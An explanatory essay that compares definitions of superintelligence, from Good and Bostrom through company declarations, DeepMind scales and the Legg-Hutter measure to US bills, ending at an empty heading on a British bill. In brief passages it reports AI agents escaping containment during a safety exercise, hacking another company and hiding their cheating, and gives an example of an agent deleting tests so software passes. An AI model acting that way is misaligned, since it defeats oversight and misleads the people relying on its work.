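# Definitions of superintelligence and what aiming to build it commits developers to

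## Where the idea came from and who says they are building it

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI (artificial superintelligence), means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades mostly mathematicians, philosophers and novelists discussed it. Since 2023, several companies that train AI models have said publicly that they intend to build it. They do not all define it the same way, and the companies, their critics and lawmakers disagree about what stating this goal commits a company to.

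### Good and Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, and each new machine could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

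Good compares the machine with a single clever person, but thousands of people across many firms contribute to a modern chip. A machine that outdoes each of them might still not outdo all of them together, and the explosion seems to require that it does. Software copies easily, so whoever has one such machine may well soon have ten thousand, but then the number of copies and the hardware to run them matter as well as how clever each one is. A writer's choice of comparison group, meaning the humans against whom a definition measures the machine, therefore matters a good deal.

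In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that excels only at mathematics would therefore not qualify. Bostrom left open whether the intellect would be a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and argued that it would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, he reworded the definition as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

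### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. A firm could use such a system like a new office worker, having it learn the accounts, draft a contract and plan a move to another building without an engineer rebuilding it between tasks. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence* gives two more specific definitions from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The other, which OpenAI shares with its investor Microsoft, is AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

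Superintelligence lies beyond AGI, but people disagree about how far. In December 2024, according to TIME, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would probably come sooner and matter much less than most people expect, and that there would be "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. No tests fail any more, but the programmer hasn't got what she wanted. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, distinguishes alignment from containment, by which he means securing and controlling a system. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he adds that if a system keeps improving itself, people will have to keep containing and aligning it forever.

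That kind of improvement is called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. For example, a model might find a way to train its successor with half the computing power. The developer could use the saved computing power to train a larger successor, which might then find another saving. In a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala list other ways an AI could improve itself, including getting better hardware, editing its own code and passing skills between copies. Good's explosion is this loop running fast. The loop could also run slowly, or eventually stop, if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

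A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A company would have one if its AI could break into every competitor's and every government's computers, and fix the security flaws in the company's own, before anyone had time to respond. Bostrom popularized the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the idea is older. In a short 2009 essay with the same title, he attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains, since other animals have stronger muscles and sharper teeth. Not every lead is decisive. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own.

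### The declarations, in date order

A frontier developer is a company training the most capable AI models of its time. A developer's declared aim is its public statement that it intends to build superintelligence. Some developers state this aim much more plainly than others.

OpenAI has the longest record. On 22 May 2023 Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which describes superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. Most of the post concerned oversight, including an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Near the end they asked why OpenAI was building the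 technology, and answered that it would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be risky and difficult. They wrote as though the work was already under way, but did not quite announce superintelligence as the company's goal.

Sutskever made that announcement first, at another company. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former Apple executive, as Fortune (2024) reported. The firm's website describes "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and the founders wrote that this was their mission, their name and their entire product roadmap. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Their declaration is harder to reinterpret later than any other, because the company has no other product. But the page does not define superintelligence.

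OpenAI's plainest statement followed in January 2025, in *Reflections*, a post on Altman's personal blog. Altman wrote that the company was now confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood, and added, "We are beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". He granted that this sounded like science fiction, and somewhat crazy even to talk about.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed on 30 July 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a one-page letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring a personal one to everyone. He explained the timing by saying, without giving figures, that over the previous few months the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably.

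Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, may not belong among the companies that say they are building superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a keynote on the subject at the company's annual conference on 24 September 2025. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), a newsletter post with an English transcript, describes the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Wu called AGI a beginning and described three stages on the way to ASI. AI first learns from humans by training on the text they have written. It then assists them by using tools and writing code to carry out tasks in the world. Finally, it surpasses them once it has direct access to raw data from the physical world and can retrain and redesign itself.

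Gao and Li reported in *Alibaba eyes artificial superintelligence as ultimate goal, says CEO* that Wu had named ASI as the company's true destination. The transcript supports a slightly weaker claim. Wu predicted that AI in general will advance to ASI, and he gave Alibaba the job of supplying the models and computing power, with 380 billion yuan of investment over three years. Alibaba's own English account of the conference five days later (Alibaba, 2025) repeated that sum (about $53 billion) and called the company a "full-stack AI service provider", but did not mention superintelligence. Wu's speech probably still counts as a declared aim, since he said the money was going into this vision, but Alibaba has committed itself far less firmly than Safe Superintelligence has.

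On 6 November 2025, Suleyman announced Microsoft's new MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead. He wrote that the team would build "humanist superintelligence", which he described as controllable and mostly specialised by field, and said Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". Microsoft's partner OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) the same day. *AI progress and recommendations* describes the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raises the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement.

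From then on OpenAI's leaders mentioned superintelligence often, usually as something already on its way. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post of 11 December, Altman wrote that in ten more years "we are almost certain to build superintelligence". That reads more like a forecast than a pledge, and "we" could mean the company or the human race. The web page for OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a 13-page set of proposals from April, opens with the phrase "As we move toward superintelligence". Goldman (2026), reporting on it for Fortune, wrote that OpenAI wanted the world to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the working day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, and that there should be limits on how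 capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, still gives OpenAI's official mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It mentions superintelligence only in a warning about a future in which a handful of companies control it and hold the power. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its declared aim of building superintelligence has to cite its blog posts and policy papers, because the mission statement mentions only AGI, a lesser aim.

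Some developers prefer another word. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to describe a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner across most relevant fields and running as millions of copies. Such a system would pass Bostrom's 1997 test or come close to passing it. Counting only the companies that use the word "superintelligence" therefore leaves out some that are working towards it.

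### Three things "commit" can mean

Suppose a firm announces that it will build a dam upstream of a town. The townspeople might say this commits the firm to something, and they could mean any of three things.

They could be thinking of what follows if the firm succeeds. Once the dam is built, a lake sits above the town, the farms upstream are under water, and whoever works the gates decides how much water the town gets. All this follows whatever the firm intends, but only if "dam" means something large, since a knee-high weir would flood nobody. Similarly, the consequences of building superintelligence depend on which definition the builder has met.

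Or they could be thinking of duties. Perhaps the firm has to ask the town first, get a licence from the state, or show its calculations to an independent engineer before it fills the lake. Any such duties would exist because the firm is doing something that could drown other people, so it can't escape them by promising nothing. Some apply long before anyone knows whether the dam will hold water, because blasting can bring down a hillside even if the firm never pours any concrete.

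Lastly, they may mean what the firm has promised, for instance that it will stop work if surveyors find a fault in the rock. A promise in a contract with the town counts for more than a line in a press release, but neither helps much if only the firm sees the survey. A firm that has promised very little can also keep all its promises and still neglect its duties.

AI developers move between these meanings. Wu was talking about consequences when he predicted that ASI would produce "super-scientists" able to cure diseases. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were talking about duties in 2023, when they wrote that companies should have to meet an extremely high standard of responsible conduct. Zuckerberg's remark that "we'll need to be rigorous about mitigating these risks" could be an admission of a duty or a promise to carry it out, and his letter doesn't make clear which. Altman and Brockman made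 a promise in their post of November 2026. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future, and they called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". The promise is incomplete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

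## How superintelligence is defined, and compared with whom

Whether a developer has built superintelligence depends on the definition, and so does whether it must now keep any promises it made about superintelligence. Most definitions in use cover thinking rather than physical work, and most allow a few exceptions with a phrase like "practically every" or "essentially all". They differ mainly in whom they compare the system with, from one clever person to the whole human race. A system could meet the least strict definition years before it met the strictest.

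### One person, or the best person in each field

Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. This is a strict standard because no one person is the best in every field. The best topologist and the best labour negotiator are different people, so a machine that only matched each of them in their own field would already be more capable than anyone who has ever lived. Like Good's definition, though, it is lenient in another way, because it compares the machine with one person at a time rather than with people working together.

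In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. At a hundred times human speed, it would finish a year's thinking in under four days. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of online reading notes on the book, adds that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on jobs that split into parts. Adding intellects or organising them better can improve it. According to Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence*, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent, so it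 can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

These forms do not all have the same comparison group. Bostrom measured the speed form against a typical human mind, so a very fast but unimaginative mind would count. He measured the collective form against every current cognitive system, which in a sense includes organizations such as research universities and oil companies. A thousand AI copies that together outdid one genius wouldn't necessarily meet that standard, because a large physics laboratory can do that too.

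*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, tries to turn comparisons like these into a scale. It rates a system on performance and generality. It measures performance as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so for English essays the comparison includes only people fluent in written English. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms 100% of humans. Generality is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. The paper calls a general system at the top level ASI, meaning that it does a wide range of tasks better than any human can.

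A system can reach that top level by any margin, so one slightly better than the best human translator would be superhuman at translation. Bostrom's definition requires a system to be much better than the best human. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and how many a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others.

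*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to sorting systems into narrow and general, and proposed five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their objection is especially relevant to superintelligence because AI improves unevenly. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that its systems could beat the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but still had serious weaknesses. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls an extreme case "savant" AI, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes as far above human ability in restricted uses and far below it elsewhere. A system that was superhuman in forty fields but very poor in ten would not be a savant, and by most definitions it would not be a superintelligence either.

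Campaigners use a similar definition. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a prohibition, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each human individually or everyone together, which are very different tests. The first reading is more natural and probably what most signatories had in mind. Suleyman's definition for Microsoft, AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, is even vaguer about which humans he means.

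No machine could outperform people at literally every task, because some tasks have a ceiling. For example, nobody can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky allows for this in *Superintelligent*, an entry for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. His definition requires a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) or "optimal" (no improvement is possible).

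Requiring a machine to surpass humans at everything still causes problems. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about* describes a machine that far surpasses any human at everything except cooking fine food. It would fail Good's 1965 definition, which covered all intellectual activities, but it could still cure cancer or conquer the earth. Somewhat looser wording is therefore sensible, though someone has to decide how loose it should be.

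### The best people using AI

OpenAI used a harder comparison in its April 2026 paper on industrial policy. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest people even when they have AI to help them. Goldman's account in Fortune left out the help from AI.

Suppose an AI reads 94% of a set of chest scans correctly, while the best radiologist gets 90% right alone and 96% with last year's AI. The AI has outperformed her by Goldman's wording but not by OpenAI's, which compares it with people who are using AI themselves. The hospital still has a good reason to employ her, because she reads scans more accurately with last year's AI than the new AI does alone.

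Morris and colleagues had noticed the same choice and left it open because they thought the answer might depend on the task. In their example, comparing a self-driving car with a person who drives without any modern safety aids isn't very informative, because the realistic alternative is a person who has them.

If the comparison group includes people using AI tools, the standard also rises as the tools improve. It depends heavily on which AI those people have. If they can use the system being tested, they can copy its answers, so it can never outperform them and no system could count as superintelligent. OpenAI presumably means weaker assistants, perhaps those on sale when the new system is finished, but its one-sentence definition doesn't specify a date.

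### A large organisation

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders compared future AI with one of the largest corporations, but as a forecast rather than a definition. Google DeepMind researchers have since used a similar comparison to define superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They acknowledge that a system that only matches experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, but they place it between AGI and ASI.

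They set the bar this high because AI is easy to copy. One ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel, as today's language models do, and it would be hard to say whether to compare it with a person or a crowd. Choosing a crowd from the start avoids the problem. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. That size might be one for playing chess and is probably several thousand for designing an airliner.

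People with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case a group could solve any problem by first building an ASI and then giving it the problem. No ASI could then outperform people. OpenAI's definition has the same problem if the smartest humans it refers to can use the system itself. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting both the tools and the time. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. It must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

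In at most one year, the system must produce a better vaccine, proof or aircraft design than 20,000 experts produce in ten. The experts' work amounts to 200,000 person-years, or about 4,400 careers of 45 years each.

The 200,000 person-years measure the human effort the system is compared with, and the system needn't do the same amount of work. It would pass if it found the right idea on the first afternoon, but fail if it did 200,000 person-years of competent work without finding it. AI has already achieved something like that quick success on individual problems. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent results includes candidate refutations, by AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Theoretical computer scientists had relied on it for about a quarter of a century. However, well under 20,000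 people had worked on that problem, and an ASI would have to do as well on virtually everything else.

Limiting the imaginary experts to 2010 technology probably prevents them from winning by building an ASI of their own. As a rough check, the world's AI researchers started from the same point in 2010, and ten years later they had GPT-3, a fluent text generator far short of superintelligence.

The speed requirement is harder to apply. Nobody can find out in one year whether an artificial hip lasts for ten, and Genewein and colleagues themselves list experiments that must run in real time among the limits on any ASI. Presumably either "virtually all tasks" allows for such exceptions, or the tenfold speed-up applies only to the thinking.

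They also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. A strong chess program already comes close to this in chess, because it plays about as well alone as it does with a grandmaster, provided the grandmaster does not interfere. This standard could be much higher than the one with 20,000 experts, because people working with powerful AI might still add something useful long after AI alone had surpassed any organisation working without it.

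Genewein and colleagues reject the stricter version because they think it invites the mistaken conclusion that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This is a better objection to the name than to the definition, which would work just as well under a more neutral label. The stricter version also has the advantage, which they don't discuss, that it can be tested. An evaluator can run a system with and without human helpers, but can't compare it with 20,000 experts working in 2010.

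### A measure with no humans in it

Genewein and colleagues don't try to draw sharp lines around AGI and ASI. For grounding they turn to a mathematical measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had published almost twenty years before. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal idea of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

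$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent. It can be a program, a person or anything else that takes in information and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, including its rules for handing out rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
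- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$.

One of their sample environments is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are loaded, an intelligent agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The reward therefore measures both what the agent knows at the start and how well it learns.

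Suppose there were only two environments, one needing a 3-bit program and the other a 10-bit program. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that scores a perfect 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one totals about 0.001. A mediocre all-rounder that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one totals about 0.063, about 60 times as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is superb in one fairly complex environment and useless in nearly all the others, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

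AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition scores as high as any agent can, is at the top of the scale. Nobody knows where humans fall on it. Legg and Hutter suggested that a human might not score very highly compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. The measure therefore can't show where "superhuman" begins until someone chooses a comparison group and finds its score.

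Nobody can calculate such a score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment, and so $K$ is not computable. Anyone using the measure has to approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test this way isn't straightforward.

The weights are also disputable. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts the razor as a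 rule for forming beliefs might doubt that it should decide how much each task counts. Most people would want a hospital, which is an extremely complicated environment, to count for more than a coin game.

Genewein and colleagues accept some of this. They note that one may criticise an average over all computable worlds as the wrong measure for AI that has to be useful in the actual one. An evaluator could restrict the set to tasks of human interest, but many of the theory's proofs about AIXI would no longer hold under a hard restriction. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally. They take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, so the exact positions of AGI and ASI matter less than the large gap between them. That is enough for their purpose of discussing how AI might get from one to the other, but a law or a promise would need a definition precise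 enough for somebody to say whether a particular system has crossed the line.

### All of humanity

The largest possible comparison group is all of humanity. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms collective human expertise. Its minimum example is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

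"More capable than all of humanity" can be read in at least three ways. The easiest to satisfy compares AI's total output with the sum of what people produce separately. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold increase in effective computing power each year. If that lasted a decade, the increase would be ten-billion-fold, and for every copy of an AI that developers can run today, they could run more copies than there are people. Even if each copy were only a competent translator, and no cleverer than today's, together they would translate far more than humanity does.

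A more demanding reading compares the system with the best result people could get if they all worked together well. Adding people doesn't guarantee a better result. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from young masters. The DeepMind definition of a collective allows for this, since the group can always hand the job to its best member. But nobody has ever tried to coordinate eight billion people, so any claim to have beaten them in this sense rests on a guess about what they could have done.

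The third reading is about the total amount of thinking. In February 2026 Altman forecast that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. Checking this would require a way to convert hours of computing into hours of human thought. The forecast could come true even if no AI solves a problem that people can't. Running more copies of a model doesn't make the model more intelligent, as Genewein and colleagues point out, though enough copies might form a very capable organisation.

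Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives a test for superintelligence that doesn't require adding up people's abilities. A system is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. For example, its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star will certainly be off, but if people could tell in advance that it would be 10% too high, the system could too, and would already have corrected it. A system is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its plans always achieve its goals at least as well as the best plan the observer can think of. The article calls a system that is efficient in both ways relative to all of humanity, in every domain, "almost surely superintelligent".

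Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares explain the idea through chess in an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the former world champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, sensible amateurs look for what they have missed. But Carlsen is not efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish, which can find real errors in his play. They stress in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* that being somewhat better isn't enough, because a moderately stronger player still makes blunders that his opponent correctly recognises. The nearest thing to an efficient system outside games is the short-term price of a heavily traded share, which very few people can predict better than the market does.

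Large companies fail this test badly. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, which suggests that many outsiders had seen the mistake for years. So a system could outperform a large company, and perhaps meet the DeepMind standard, while still making errors that people could predict. In theory, a system could also pass the efficiency test without ever doing better than humanity's best plans, since it only has to equal them.

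A commenter on the Arbital page objected that hardly anything of interest changes at this threshold. The commenter argued that AI becomes dangerous and valuable well before it is better than people in every way, so almost none of its important effects require efficiency, even though efficiency is enough to produce many of them. Yudkowsky concedes much the same in his own entry on superintelligence, where he expects most alignment problems to appear before AI reaches that level and advises writers to name the more specific ability that causes each one. If both are right, a developer that waited for superintelligence in Arbital's sense before taking precautions would take them too late.

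### One system and a hundred tasks

A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose an evaluator tests a system called Kestrel on 100 equally weighted cognitive tasks, from drafting a will to planning a vaccination campaign. Kestrel beats the best living person at 97 of them, 95 by a wide margin. It draws at two that have a ceiling, noughts and crosses and adding up a column of figures, and loses at one, devising a tasting menu. It wins less often against stronger opposition. None of the definitions sets a pass mark, so 95 tasks will count here as "practically every", "essentially all" or "virtually all", and the same mark will apply where a definition gives no share.

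| Definition | What Kestrel has to do at each task | Tasks passed | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Beat every individual human | 97 | Yes |
| Bostrom (1997) | Beat the best human by a wide margin | 95 | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute, humans taken singly | Beat every individual human by a wide margin | 95 | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | Win by a wide margin, or perform perfectly | 97 | No, needs all 100 |
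| OpenAI (April 2026) | Beat the best humans using AI | 78 | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | Beat 20,000 experts' ten-year result within a year | 52 | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Beat the best that coordinated humanity could do | 41 | No |
| Arbital | Make no error that any person or group could predict | 35 | No, needs all 100 |
| The "human obsolescence" alternative | Do as well alone as with human helpers | 30 | No |

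Kestrel's developer could announce that it had built superintelligence and cite Morris and colleagues or Bostrom. A critic who preferred the DeepMind bar could reply that Kestrel was barely halfway to superintelligence. The two would agree about what Kestrel can do. Either could also cite the Future of Life Institute's wording, because if "all humans" means everyone together, Kestrel's score under it drops from 95 to at most 41.

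The table leaves out two readings of "more than all humanity", one based on combined output and the other on the amount of thinking done in data centres. Suppose the developer can run 100 million copies of Kestrel, and each does as much acceptable work in a day as 100 people. Together they match the output of ten billion people, which is more than are alive. Kestrel then exceeds humanity's combined output at nearly everything on the list, but still fails to beat a coordinated humanity at 59 tasks out of 100. The amount of thinking done in data centres depends on how much hardware the world has, so no test of Kestrel could settle the second reading.

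The pass mark matters nearly as much as the comparison group. If half the tasks were enough, Kestrel would also be superintelligent by OpenAI's definition and, narrowly, by the DeepMind one. If the pass mark were 98, it would not meet any definition in the table.

A count also doesn't show which tasks are missing. It hardly matters if Kestrel can't devise a tasting menu. But if designing a better AI is one of the 52 tasks at which it beats 20,000 experts, Good's loop could start, and a successor might soon pass most of the other 48. Kestrel might instead stay roughly where it is for years if AI design is among those 48. Two systems with the same score could therefore lead to very different futures, so a developer deciding how careful to be would want to know how its system does at AI design before looking at the total.

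No evaluator could fill in most of this table for a real system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels of AGI work, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. These gaps affect even the top rows. The lower rows compare the system with groups of people that don't exist. The closest substitute is probably a problem that a large research field has already worked on for ten years or more, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because an evaluator can look up how far people got. But such problems are mostly in mathematics and science, and there is no similar record of how well 20,000 coordinated experts would negotiate a peace treaty or run a school system.

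## Definitions in bills and proposed limits

A company that defines superintelligence vaguely risks only disagreement, but a criminal ban needs a precise definition because people can go to prison for breaking it. Engineers have to be able to tell beforehand whether a project would be a crime, and prosecutors have to be able to prove afterwards that it was. American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people can't understand, and they tend to resolve real doubts about a law's meaning in the defendant's favour.

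A further problem with a ban on development is that evaluators can only measure what a system can do once it exists, while supporters want the ban to apply before then. Drafters have mostly responded by adding a second threshold that a project reaches earlier, such as an amount of computing power or a dangerous skill. That threshold may matter more than the definition of superintelligence.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

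In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) proposed to ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that meets either of two tests. The first covers AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

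The first test seems to have become harder to meet by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press report on ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), also uses "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed".

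None of these versions specifies which humans the AI is compared with. Suppose a model does at least as well as a typical adult at 75 of 100 cognitive tasks, beats the typical adult at 65, and beats the best expert at 12. Under the summary's wording, the model is probably illegal, because 75 tasks is a broad range. Under the bill's wording, it is illegal if "human" means a typical adult, because it beats the typical adult at most of the tasks, but legal if "human" means the best expert in each field.

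Real models may be close to this. The leading models on sale in 2026 translate, write software, and answer exam questions in medicine and law better than most people can, so the summary's first test very likely covers them already. The bill's version might cover them too. A defence lawyer could reply with a list of tasks at which the models are still worse than most people, and there is no official list of domains to settle how many count. As most developers use the terms, the first test describes AGI rather than superintelligence.

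The sponsors presumably don't want to outlaw chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But a court would start with the words of the statute, and those words matter a lot because the ban is permanent and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

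The second test is closer to what worries the sponsors, but evaluators can't check it directly, because that would mean letting a system try to disempower humanity. They would have to infer whether it could succeed from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion and long-range planning, and experts would disagree about how strong that evidence is.

The bill would impose an immediate pause on the most advanced systems short of superintelligence, covering those trained with $10^{25}$ or more computing operations. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan writes, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would also have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before any public release. A person who broke the ban or the pause could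 get up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves it.

Casar also told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. If Casar is right, this clause threatens existing models more clearly than the first test does. The sponsors' announcement referred to an incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating.

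Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had used narrower wording a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than a ban. It defines superintelligence as AI that meets all three of the following conditions, or that someone could easily modify to meet them. The AI must match or exceed human performance across most domains, work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly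 evade human control. A highly capable system that only answers questions would fail the second condition. The third is weaker than it looks, because experts could dispute what counts as "potentially" and "plausibly".

### The British bill

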